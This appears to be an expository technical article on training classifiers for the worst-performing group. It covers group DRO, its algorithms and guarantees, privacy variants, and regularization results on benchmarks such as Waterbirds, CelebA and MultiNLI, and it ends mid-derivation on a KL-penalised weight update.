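# Training for the worst-performing group: group DRO, agnostic federated learning and invariance penalties

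## Average accuracy, groups and distribution shift

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as the kind of bird it shows. Engineers fit its parameters to labelled examples and usually judge it by average accuracy, the share of new examples that it labels correctly. That average can be high even when the classifier fails on nearly every member of a small group, such as patients from one hospital or comments that mention one religion. Several training methods try to prevent this. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss. Agnostic federated learning does the same for participants in a network where each keeps its own data. Invariance penalties, such as invariant risk minimization (IRM), push a model towards a rule that works the same way under different conditions.

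### Risk and the average

A loss function $\ell(\theta;(x,y))$ measures how bad the prediction of a model with parameters $\theta$ is on an input $x$ whose true label is $y$. The risk of the model on a distribution $P$ is its expected loss there:

$$R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(\theta;(x,y))]$$

If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the risk is simply the error rate. Nobody knows $P$ itself, only a sample of $n$ training examples, so standard training minimises the average over the sample. This is empirical risk minimization (ERM):

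$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}}=\arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))$$

Suppose that 95% of the examples belong to group A and 5% to group B. A model that is right on all of A and wrong on all of B has an average accuracy of 95%, while a model that is right on 94% of each group averages 94%. But if A and B are equally common once the models are in use, the first model's average drops to 50% and the second's stays at 94%. Even on the original data, the first model's worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group where it does worst, is 0%, compared with 94% for the second.

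If $R_g$ is the risk on group $g$ and the mixture weight $q_g$ is that group's share of the data, the average risk is $R(\theta)=\sum_g q_g R_g(\theta)$. With weights of 0.95 for group A and 0.05 for group B, one point of accuracy on A counts as much as 19 points on B. ERM therefore usually favours A when the two conflict, even when the optimisation works correctly.

### Groups and spurious correlations

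Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built an image dataset, Waterbirds, in which this arithmetic holds almost to the digit. They cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type are on the matching background. *SAGE* (2026), a recent paper on the same problem, lists the counts:

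| Group | Training images | Share | Validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 467 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 466 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 133 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 133 |

A rule that predicts the label from the background alone is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95.0%). It is wrong on the other 240, including all 56 images of waterbirds on land.

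The link between background and bird type is a spurious correlation, one that holds in the training data but may fail at test time. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example. People mostly photograph cows in green pastures and camels in deserts, so a network can fit the pictures by labelling green scenes "cow" and beige scenes "camel", but it then misclassifies a cow on a beach. The paper calls a correlation spurious if we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. Calling a correlation spurious is therefore partly a judgement about where the model will be used, which no single dataset can settle.

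A group is a labelled part of the data, and the choice of groups can hide a model's failures. Sagawa and colleagues form one group for each combination of attribute and label, so two backgrounds and two bird types give four groups. If they had grouped the images by background alone, the background rule would score 98% on land and 85% on water, and neither figure would look alarming. The failure is visible only when the groups separate the images where the correlation between background and bird type holds from those where it doesn't.

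Each training example is a triple $(x,y,g)$ of input, label and group. At test time the model receives only $x$, so it cannot use the group label to choose a prediction rule. Computing worst-group accuracy still requires $g$ for the test examples. Collecting these annotations is a real burden, and *MaskTune* (2022) argues that in practice nobody can recognise and label every subgroup in a dataset. Some later methods train without group labels, but *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that current algorithms still rely on group-labelled validation data to choose among trained models.

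In the validation and test sets of Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues split each bird type evenly between the two backgrounds, because the rare groups would otherwise have too few images to measure. A rule that predicts the bird type from the background is right on only half of such a set, but it would still score 95% on the "average accuracy" they report, which weights each group by its share of the training data. They also warn that a balanced validation set makes tuning easier than in an ordinary application, where the validation data would be as skewed as the training data. *MaskTune* reports that some landbirds are mislabeled as waterbirds because of similar species names, and offers a corrected version of the dataset.

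Three other datasets with groups recur in this literature.

CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities. The label is hair colour, blond or dark, and the attribute is gender, which gives four groups. The smallest group, blond men, has 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. By the counts in *SAGE*, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, although *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) describes the correlation as most women being blond. Gender alone would therefore be a poor guide to hair colour in women, and the shortcut is to treat "man" as strong evidence for "dark".

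In MultiNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The crowdworkers who wrote the sentences often used "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" to make a contradiction, so the presence of a negation word is the spurious attribute. Each of the three labels occurs with and without a negation word, which makes six groups. The smallest group, entailment with a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

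CivilComments holds about 450,000 comments on online articles, which crowdworkers rated as toxic or not. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, defines two groups, toxic and non-toxic, for each of eight identities that a comment may mention (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White), making 16 in total. The groups are split by label because a classifier could be equally accurate on two identities while wrongly flagging harmless comments about one and missing toxic comments about the other. A comment that mentions several identities belongs to several groups, and many comments belong to none.

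These datasets remain in use; *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) runs its tests on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) criticizes such benchmarks for posing one small task and assuming that the groups are known beforehand. It tests large pretrained vision-language models on spurious correlations from general settings. The best model scored 37.9%, so the failure is evidently not confined to small classifiers.

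### Clients and environments

In federated learning, the data is divided by who owns it. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the approach in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) for mobile phones, whose photographs and typed text are often too private or too bulky to upload. Each participant, or client, keeps its own examples, and a central server coordinates the training. In each round of their algorithm, federated averaging, the server sends the current parameters to a random fraction of the clients. Each chosen client $k$ runs some passes of gradient descent over its own $n_k$ examples and sends back the updated parameters. The server then averages these, weighting each client by its amount of data. The algorithm aims to reduce $\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\hat R_k(\theta)$, where $\hat R_k$ is the average loss on client $k$'s data and $n$ is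 the total number of examples. This is the ERM objective on the pooled data, so a client with 5% of the data has the same small weight as group B above.

Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, call federated learning cross-device when the clients are phones and cross-silo when they are institutions, such as hospitals or banks. A cross-silo network typically has between 2 and 100 clients, and the server can address each by name. A cross-device network may have up to ten billion clients. The server cannot single out a given phone, and most phones take part in a task only once. Someone trying to protect the worst-performing client can therefore identify the clients in a cross-silo network, but can hardly do so in a cross-device one.

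An environment is a set of data collected under one condition, such as a single place, period or measuring instrument. Arjovsky and colleagues note that common practice discards this information. The original NIST handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions, but the makers of its successor, MNIST, shuffled the writers so that the training and test sets would be similar. Keeping environments separate makes it possible to see which correlations vary between them. For example, if 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on grass and 90% in another's, the correlation between cows and grass is strong but varies by country.

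Groups, clients and environments are all written as a distribution $P_g$ with a risk $R_g$, but they are not interchangeable. Every example in the group "waterbird on land" has the same label, so the best classifier for that group is a constant. An environment normally contains every label, so its best classifier can depend on the input, as invariance methods require.

Arjovsky and colleagues made Colored MNIST for this purpose, with environments instead of groups. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 (label 0) from 5–9 (label 1). They flip a quarter of the labels at random, then colour each image red for label 1 and green for label 0, but swap the colour with a probability of 20% in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment. A classifier that identifies every digit correctly from its shape is right 75% of the time in all three environments. A rule that uses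 only colour is right 80% and 90% of the time in the training environments, and 10% of the time in the test environment.

### How the test data can differ

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution a model is trained on and the one it is later used on. Koh and colleagues write both as mixtures of the same component distributions $P_g$, with $P^{\text{train}}=\sum_g q_g^{\text{train}}P_g$ and $P^{\text{test}}=\sum_g q_g^{\text{test}}P_g$, and use the weights to distinguish two problems. In subpopulation shift, every component of the test data also occurs in training, but in different proportions. CivilComments is an example, and performance is usually measured on the worst group. In domain generalization, the test components have zero weight in training. One of the WILDS datasets trains tumour detectors on tissue from some hospitals and tests them on tissue from another,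 where laboratories may stain the slides differently. A second trains on photographs from over 200 wildlife cameras and tests on cameras in new places. Performance in domain generalization is usually averaged over the new domains.

A dataset can involve both domain generalization and subpopulation shift. One WILDS dataset of satellite images has training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 onwards, and scores a model by its accuracy on the worst continent-sized region. The test years are new to the model, but the regions also appear in training. Yang and colleagues count attributes that never occur in training as a kind of subpopulation shift, along with spurious correlations, rare attributes and rare classes, while Koh and colleagues class unseen attributes as domain generalization. Koh and colleagues' narrower definition of subpopulation shift is more useful here, because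 reweighting the training groups can imitate any mixture of them but cannot produce a missing group.

Distribution shifts also differ in what changes. In covariate shift, the inputs change while the relation of input to label, $P(y\mid x)$, stays the same. Avent and colleagues give the example of people who write the same words with different slant and stroke width. In concept shift, the relation changes. For example, the correct next word for the same sentence may differ between keyboard users. A single model can in principle be right for everybody under covariate shift, but this may be impossible under concept shift. Avent and colleagues suggest that some personalisation, with different models for different clients, may be essential in that case.

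Colored MNIST is a case of concept shift. In the first training environment, a red 7 has label 1 with probability (0.75 × 0.8) / (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2), or 92%. In the test environment, the same image has label 1 with probability 25%. Waterbirds is closer to covariate shift, since the bird determines the label on any background. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) says the dataset likely also has label shift, a change in how common each class is. This label shift is small in the original split, where waterbirds are 23% of the training images and 22% of the validation images.

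### A low largest risk or a stable rule

One aim is to choose $\theta$ to minimize the largest risk, $\max_g R_g(\theta)$. The other is to find a prediction rule that stays the same across environments, in the hope that it will also hold in unsampled ones. On Waterbirds, the first aim is enough to rule out the background shortcut, which has 100% error on two of the four groups. On Colored MNIST, the two aims lead to different rules. The largest error across the two training environments is 20% for the colour rule and 25% for the digit rule, so minimizing the largest training error would select the colour rule, but only the digit rule keeps its accuracy when the colours reverse.

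## Minimising the largest group risk

Group DRO replaces the average in the training objective with a maximum over the $m$ groups:

$$\theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g\in\{1,\dots,m\}}R_g(\theta)$$

Training replaces $R_g$ with $\hat R_g$, the average loss over the $n_g$ examples of group $g$. The objective therefore doesn't weight groups by size. On Waterbirds, it equals the average loss on the 56 images of waterbirds on land whenever that loss is the highest of the four groups, however many landbirds the model classifies correctly.

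### Why the worst mixture is a single group

Distributionally robust optimization in general starts from an uncertainty set $\mathcal{Q}$, a collection of possible test distributions, and minimises the largest risk on any of them. If the true test distribution belongs to $\mathcal{Q}$, the model's risk there cannot exceed that largest risk. Group DRO takes as its uncertainty set every mixture of the training groups:

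$$\mathcal{Q}=\Big\{\sum_{g=1}^m q_gP_g \;:\; q_g\ge 0,\ \sum_{g=1}^m q_g=1\Big\}$$

This set has infinitely many members, but only $m$ of them need checking. The risk on a mixture is $\sum_g q_gR_g(\theta)$, a weighted average of the group risks, so it is never larger than the largest group risk and equals it when $q$ puts all its weight on the worst group. With risks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, for example, the weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) give a risk of 0.19, and no weights give more than 0.4, the risk of the third group alone. Geometrically, the allowed weights form a simplex (a line segment for two groups, a triangle for three) whose corners are the single groups, and a linear function on a simplex has its maximum at a corner.

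A bound on the worst group's risk therefore also bounds the risk under any subpopulation shift that changes only the proportions of the groups. It no longer applies if the distribution within a group changes, for example if one group has more blurred pictures in the test data.

Sagawa and colleagues tested how much the exact choice of groups matters by withholding the gender attribute on CelebA. They instead built 64 groups from hair colour, lipstick (which is related to gender) and four distractors such as eyeglasses and smiling. Group DRO trained with these groups reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% on the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when trained with the right groups and 37.8% for ERM. A good proxy for the spurious attribute preserved most of the benefit in this test.

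### A ball around the training data

Many earlier methods define the uncertainty set as all distributions within a distance $\delta$ of the training distribution, often measured by an f-divergence such as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The worst-case distribution in this set can give more weight to any individual example, not just to whole groups.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that this freedom defeats the purpose in classification. When the loss only counts mistakes, the worst distribution in the ball shifts weight onto the misclassified examples. These all have the same loss, so the result depends on the number of mistakes and not on which examples are misclassified. As long as the worst-case risk is below 1, a model with a lower ordinary error rate also has a lower worst-case risk.

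The first model from the previous section is wrong on all of group B, which is 5% of the data, and on nothing else. The second is wrong on 6% of each group. If the uncertainty set allows the weight of any example to rise up to fivefold, the worst-case error is 25% for the first model and 30% for the second, so this objective selects the first model even though it fails on all of B. Group DRO selects the second model, because its largest group error is 6%, compared with 100% for the first.

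Training normally uses a smooth loss instead of counting mistakes, but this doesn't help much. Hu and colleagues show that, for binary classification, a solution of the ball objective is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, which reacts more strongly to outliers. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (Chen, Shi and Soh, 2026) shows that group DRO is a special case of optimising over a ball in a less common distance, the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares the distances between points in one dataset with those in another.

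### From categories and topics to group DRO

Hu and colleagues' own remedy was to reweight whole categories. The user sorts the training examples into categories, and the uncertainty set contains only changes in their proportions, again within a radius $\delta$. For the KL divergence, the worst proportions have a closed form:

$$q_g\propto n_g\exp\!\big(\hat R_g(\theta)/\gamma\big)$$

A quick search finds the value of $\gamma$ that puts the proportions exactly at distance $\delta$. The experiments used linear classifiers on eight datasets, with the class labels as categories. On one of them, Adult, ERM had an ordinary error of 15.3% and a worst-case error of 30.4% over the allowed class proportions. Reweighting individual examples gave almost the same errors, 15.4% and 30.4%. Reweighting categories raised the ordinary error to 18.7% but cut the worst-case error to 19.1%. This method had the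 lowest worst-case error on seven of the eight datasets.

Language models have a similar problem with rare kinds of text. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, measured it by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A model trained only on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on such reviews, while one trained on a mix containing 90% newswire text had a perplexity of 43. They clustered sentences into ten topics and minimised the loss on the worst mixture of topics in which no topic exceeded $1/\alpha$ times its share of the training data.

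Under a cap, the worst mixture generally contains more than one topic. Suppose that three topics, listed from highest loss to lowest, make up 10%, 20% and 70% of the data, and that $\alpha$ is 0.2. The first topic can rise to at most 50%, so the worst mixture is half the first topic and half the second.

This method lowered perplexity on the reviews by 5.5 points compared with standard training. Without topics, the worst case could be any set of sentences, and perplexity exceeded 80 because the hardest sentences were often garbled and unlike any realistic test data. Oren and colleagues also measured each topic's loss relative to a baseline, an early form of the excess-risk objectives covered later.

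Sagawa and colleagues dropped the radius and the cap, allowing any mixture of the groups. They applied this objective to large neural classifiers and defined the groups using a known spurious correlation.

### The online algorithm

A direct way to minimise the largest group risk would be to compute every group's average loss, find the worst group and take a gradient step on it alone. Each step would then need a pass over the whole dataset. Oren and colleagues avoided this by keeping a running average of each topic's loss and training mainly on the topics that currently looked worst. Sagawa and colleagues found this unstable in some settings, since a topic can enter or leave the worst set abruptly. Their algorithm changes the weights gradually. It starts from equal weights, $q_g=1/m$, and repeats four operations:

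1. Draw a group $g$ uniformly at random, and an example $(x,y)$ from that group.
2. Multiply the group's weight $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q\,\ell(\theta;(x,y)))$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
4. Move the parameters against the weighted gradient: $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\nabla\ell(\theta;(x,y))$.

The second and third operations together are called exponentiated gradient ascent. Because they multiply instead of adding, the weights always stay positive.

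The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a full-batch version, which updates every group at once from its average loss. With two groups and $\eta_q=0.5$, one update looks like this:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Old weight | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Factor, exp(0.5 × loss) | 1.105 | 1.649 |
| Old weight × factor | 0.553 | 0.824 |
| New weight | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The parameters then move against $0.40\,\nabla\hat R_1+0.60\,\nabla\hat R_2$. The new weights depend only on the difference between the two losses. If the losses stayed at these values, the ratio of group 2's weight to group 1's would grow by a factor of $\exp(0.4)\approx1.49$ at each update, and group 2 would have 98% of the weight after ten updates. But the gradient steps normally lower group 2's loss. The weights stop changing when the two losses are equal, and if group 1's loss becomes the larger one,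 its weight increases again.

The one-example version is noisier. Starting again from equal weights, a draw from group 2 raises that group's weight to 0.62, but a draw from group 1 also raises group 1's weight, to 0.52, even though group 1 has the lower loss. Over many draws, weight shifts toward group 2 because its increases are larger.

The step size $\eta_q$ controls how quickly the weights respond. If it is zero, the weights stay equal and the algorithm trains on a balanced sample of the groups. If it is very large, nearly all the weight moves to whichever group has just had a high loss. In practice, Sagawa and colleagues use small batches and momentum. They report a running time within 5% of ordinary stochastic gradient descent, since computing the loss and its gradient takes most of the time.

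### How many examples it takes

For convex losses there is a guarantee. Suppose that the loss is convex in $\theta$ and lies between 0 and $B_\ell$, that its gradients are no longer than $B_\nabla$, and that $\theta$ ranges over a convex set within distance $B_\Theta$ of the origin. Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the worst-group risk of the average of the first $T$ parameter vectors, minus the lowest worst-group risk that any allowed parameters achieve. Sagawa and colleagues prove that

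$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T]\le 2m\sqrt{\frac{10\,(B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2+B_\ell^2\log m)}{T}}$$

Reducing the error bound to $\varepsilon$ requires on the order of $m^2\log m/\varepsilon^2$ examples, where $m$ is the number of groups. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as many examples, and keeping it fixed while the number of groups doubles takes roughly four times as many.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, trace the extra factor of $m$ to the uniform draw. Each group is drawn only once in $m$ steps on average. To estimate all the group losses without bias, the algorithm has to multiply the one loss it observes by $m$ and enter zero for the rest, which gives the estimates high variance. If it instead draws one example from every group at each step, the total number of examples needed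 falls to the order of $m\log m/\varepsilon^2$. This is within a factor of order $\log m$ of the known worst-case lower bound, $m/\varepsilon^2$.

Zhang and colleagues reach the same total with one example per step. They draw the group with probability $q_g$ instead of uniformly, so the gradient for $\theta$ needs no rescaling. They update the weights with a bandit algorithm, which learns only from the outcome of the chosen option. The algorithm adds a small bias to the estimated losses, which greatly reduces their variance. Ignoring constants, the total is lower than the original bound by a factor of six for the six groups of MultiNLI and a factor of 100 for 100 groups.

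Some applications cannot supply either exactly one example per step or one from every group, for instance because the number of human reviewers varies from day to day. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that accepts any number $r$ of examples per step from 1 to $m$, the number of groups, and $r$ may change at every step. When $r$ is at least 2, the algorithm draws one group according to the current weights and the other $r-1$ uniformly from the remaining groups. With $r$ fixed, the error after $t$ steps is of order $\sqrt{m\log m/(rt)}$, so a larger $r$ reduces the number of steps needed to reach a given error but not the total number of examples.

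To do better than the worst-case rate, a method has to assume something about the groups. *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Nguyen, Mehta and Guzmán, 2024) assumes that at any setting of the parameters, at most $\beta$ groups have risks at least $\lambda$ above all the others. Its algorithm restricts the weights to those groups, which replaces $m$ by $\beta$ in the term that dominates for small $\varepsilon$. This is a large reduction if, for example, $m = 100$ and $\beta = 5$. The basic version first needs on the order of $md/\lambda^2$ examples, for a model with $d$ parameters, to identify these groups, so it helps only when the target error is much smaller than $\lambda$. In the paper's experiments, the assumption about the groups held near the best solution.

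All these results assume that the learner can draw fresh examples from any group on demand, which is seldom possible for the rare groups that motivate the method. Zhang and colleagues also study the case where each group has a fixed number of examples. One of their algorithms uses larger batches from groups with more examples and reaches an error of order $(1/n_{\min}+1/\sqrt{n_g})\log m$ on group $g$, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in that group and $n_{\min}$ is the number in the smallest group. A large group therefore benefits from its extra data instead of learning only as fast as the smallest group.

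Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the bounds above do not apply to the models in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. For the non-convex case, *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) proves convergence for a single neuron with squared loss. Its method updates both the parameters and the group weights, and it replaces the true gradient with a better-behaved substitute because the neuron's activation function may not be differentiable. Khan and Xu (2026) study much broader classes of models in *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems*. They bound the number of examples needed to reach a nearly stationary point, where small changes to the parameters or group weights bring almost no improvement, but such a point need not be close to the lowest achievable worst-group risk.

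### Training under differential privacy

Group labels often describe people, which makes privacy a natural companion requirement. Differential privacy limits the influence of any single training record. Replacing one record may change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\rho}$, apart from a small additive slack, and a smaller $\rho$ means stricter privacy. Zhou and Bassily (2024), in *Differentially Private Worst-group Risk Minimization*, began the systematic study of worst-group training under this constraint. For convex losses, $n$ examples in total and $d$ parameters, one of their algorithms reaches an error of order

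$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}+\frac{m\sqrt d}{n\rho}$$

up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the best possible rate without privacy, and the second is the price of privacy. With ten groups, a million examples and $\rho=1$, the first term is about 0.003. The second is 0.001 for 10,000 parameters, but 0.1 for 100 million. Privacy is thus nearly free for small models and expensive for large ones, at least according to this bound.

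The usual way to train neural networks privately is to clip each example's gradient to a maximum length and add random noise to the sum. Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026) explain in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* that clipping conflicts with group weights. When batches are sampled uniformly from the whole dataset, the gradient of an example in group $g$ must be multiplied by $q_g n/n_g$. For a waterbird on land with weight $q_g = 1/4$, this factor is about 21. Clipping may then cut the enlarged gradient back to the same length as other examples' gradients.

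Their algorithm applies the weights through sampling. A group with weight $q_g$ supplies that share of each batch, so the algorithm doesn't need to scale up the group's gradients. Sampling a small group heavily exposes its members more, so the algorithm lowers the clipping threshold for heavily sampled groups until every group's privacy loss per step is within the same limit. In their experiments, it achieved substantially higher worst-group accuracy than earlier private methods with no loss of average accuracy. Whatever the weights, privacy caps a group's total influence on each update roughly in proportion to the group's size, so larger groups can overwhelm a very small one.

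### Could fixed weights do the same job?

Importance weighting is a simpler approach that fixes a weight for each group in advance and minimises the weighted average loss. For convex losses, some choice of weights reproduces the group DRO solution. Under mild conditions, swapping the minimum over $\theta$ and the maximum over $q$ does not change the value of the problem. There is then a pair $(\theta^*,q^*)$ in which $q^*$ is a worst mixture for $\theta^*$ and $\theta^*$ minimises the risk on $q^*$.

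Suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta$, and its risks on two groups are $R_1=\theta^2$ and $R_2=4(1-\theta)^2$. The larger risk is lowest at $\theta=2/3$, where both risks are about 0.44. Minimising a weighted average of the risks gives the same answer if the weights are 2/3 on $R_1$ and 1/3 on $R_2$. Equal weights give $\theta=0.8$ and a worst-group risk of 0.64. The right weights depend on how the two risks trade off near the solution, not on the sizes of the groups, so finding them amounts to solving the group DRO problem.

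For non-convex losses, suitable weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues show this with two data points, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and a single parameter between 0 and 1. The lowest worst-case loss is 0.6, at $\theta^*$. Any weighting that gives $z_1$ at least as much weight as $z_2$ selects $\theta_1$, where the loss on $z_2$ is 1.0. Any weighting that gives $z_2$ more weight selects $\theta_2$, where the loss on $z_1$ is 1.0.

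For example, suppose that $\theta_1$ has no loss on $z_1$ and that $\theta^*$ has a loss of 0.6 on both points. With equal weights, $\theta_1$ has an average loss of 0.5, which is lower than that of $\theta^*$, and shifting weight towards $z_1$ lowers it further. If the losses were convex, the value halfway between $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ would have a loss of at most 0.5 on each point, so it would be better than $\theta^*$ on both. The counterexample concerns which parameters minimise each objective, and it doesn't guarantee that the online algorithm will find $\theta^*$.

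Sagawa and colleagues also compared the methods on real data. Their importance-weighting baseline, upweighting, samples each group with equal probability. Group DRO's advantage depends on regularization, which they tuned for all three methods. They stopped training at the highest worst-group validation accuracy. The table gives test accuracies in percent, with standard deviations in brackets for the worst group.

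| Dataset | Measure | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 63.7 (1.9) | 88.0 (1.3) | 91.4 (1.1) |
| | Average | 97.0 | 95.1 | 93.5 |
| CelebA | Worst group | 47.8 (3.7) | 83.3 (2.8) | 88.9 (2.3) |
| | Average | 94.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| MultiNLI | Worst group | 66.4 (1.6) | 64.8 (1.6) | 77.7 (1.4) |
| | Average | 82.8 | 81.2 | 81.4 |

On the two image datasets, upweighting achieves most of group DRO's improvement over ERM. Group DRO leads upweighting by 3.4 and 5.6 points, which is at most about twice the sampling error of the difference, so these leads are only suggestive. On MultiNLI, group DRO leads by 12.9 points, about six times the sampling error, and upweighting does no better than ERM.

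Sagawa and colleagues attribute the MultiNLI result to overemphasis on the rare group at the expense of the others. Equal sampling draws each example of entailment with a negation word about 23 times as often as ordinary training does, even after the model has fitted those examples. Group DRO shifts weight away from that group once its training loss falls below the others'.

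## When low training loss does not protect the worst group

Group DRO sets its weights using only the training losses. This is enough when a model is too simple to fit all its data, because lowering one group's loss then usually raises another's. But a large neural network can often fit every training example, including all 56 waterbirds on land, which brings every group's training loss close to zero. Since the loss cannot be negative, such a network already nearly minimizes both the ERM and group DRO objectives. Increasing a group's weight $q_g$ then has little effect, because each example's gradient is close to zero and stays so when multiplied by the larger weight.

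The objective leaves out the difference between training and test data. The generalization gap of group $g$ is its true risk minus its training loss:

$$\delta_g(\theta)=R_g(\theta)-\hat R_g(\theta)$$

The worst-group risk is therefore $\max_g(\hat R_g+\delta_g)$. When all the training losses are near zero, this is the largest gap, which group DRO neither measures nor limits. Small groups tend to have large gaps because a network can memorise a few dozen images without learning what they have in common. Sagawa and colleagues trained an ERM network on CelebA in the standard way. It correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group, but only 41.1% of the test images in the worst group. Its average accuracy fell much less, from 100% in training to 94.8% on the test set.

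### Regularization and where the errors fall

Regularization restricts how closely a network can fit its training data. Sagawa and colleagues tried two kinds on pretrained networks, a ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. The first, an L2 penalty, adds $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss to discourage large parameters. They raised $\lambda$ from its usual value of 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The second, early stopping, ends training before the network has fitted all the training data. They stopped after one pass over the images, instead of 300 on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA, and after 3 passes instead of 20 on MultiNLI. The table gives test accuracies in percent.

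| Dataset | Training | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| | Strong L2 penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| | Early stopping | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Standard | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| | Strong L2 penalty | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| | Early stopping | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
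| MultiNLI | Standard | 82.5 | 65.7 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| | Early stopping | 82.8 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

On the image datasets, regularization without group DRO lowered accuracy on the worst group. A network that cannot fit all its training data must get some examples wrong, and the training objective determines which ones. Under the strong penalty, ERM classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images correctly on Waterbirds and 40.4% on CelebA, while group DRO classified 97.5% and 93.4% correctly. The penalty also shrank the generalization gaps, so group DRO kept most of its training accuracy on the test images. Sagawa and colleagues point out that Byrd and Lipton had seen something similar with importance weighting, which has little effect on neural networks without regularization.

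The table's row for standard training on Waterbirds does not fit this account. Both networks reached 100% training accuracy on every group, yet group DRO's worst-group test accuracy was 17 points higher. A likely reason is that many different parameter settings fit all the training data and so score well under both objectives, and the group weights affect which of these settings training reaches. On CelebA and MultiNLI, however, the methods were within a point of each other.

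The right kind of regularization also depends on the model. Sagawa and colleagues found that only early stopping improved BERT's worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI. They also tried seven L2 penalties, from 0.01 to 10, and none of them helped.

### Adjusting for group size

Even a regularized network generalizes unevenly. In the Waterbirds network trained with group DRO and a strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test for the smallest group and by 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add an estimate of each group's gap to its training loss:

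$$\min_\theta\max_g\Big\{\hat R_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big\}$$

The $1/\sqrt{n_g}$ factor comes from standard generalization bounds, which shrink at about that rate as data accumulates. The constant $C$ is tuned on the validation set.

The best value on Waterbirds was $C=2$, which adds 0.27 to the loss for waterbirds on land (56 images) and 0.03 to the loss for landbirds on land (3,498 images). If the algorithm balances the adjusted losses, the small group's training loss ends up 0.23 below the large group's. Worst-group test accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, removing more than a third of that group's errors, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. At $C=4$ the adjustment was too large, so the small groups did better and the large ones did worse. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points, from 86.7% to 87.8%, which is less than the sampling error of these figures.

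The adjustment is a constant for each group, so it has no gradient and affects training only by changing the group weights. It cannot replace regularization, because in a network that has fitted all the training data, it would shift weight to the smallest group, whose gradient is close to zero.

### When one group takes all the weight

The opposite problem arises if a group's loss stays high despite training, perhaps because its labels are noisy or its examples are hard. The exponential update then keeps raising that group's weight until the other groups have little effect on training. Johnny, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification*, describe this collapse as a risk on small medical datasets. One of their tasks is to sort chest scans into four diagnoses, with a group for each combination of diagnosis and gender. The smallest group, women with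 squamous cell carcinoma, has five training scans.

Their remedy is a penalty on the KL divergence between the weights and equal weights. Placed inside the maximisation over $q$, with strength $\alpha$, such a penalty has a simple effect:

$$\max_q\Big\{\sum_g q_g\hat R_g-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,\text{equal})\Big\}\quad\text{gives}\quad q_g\propto\exp(\hat R_g/\alpha)$$

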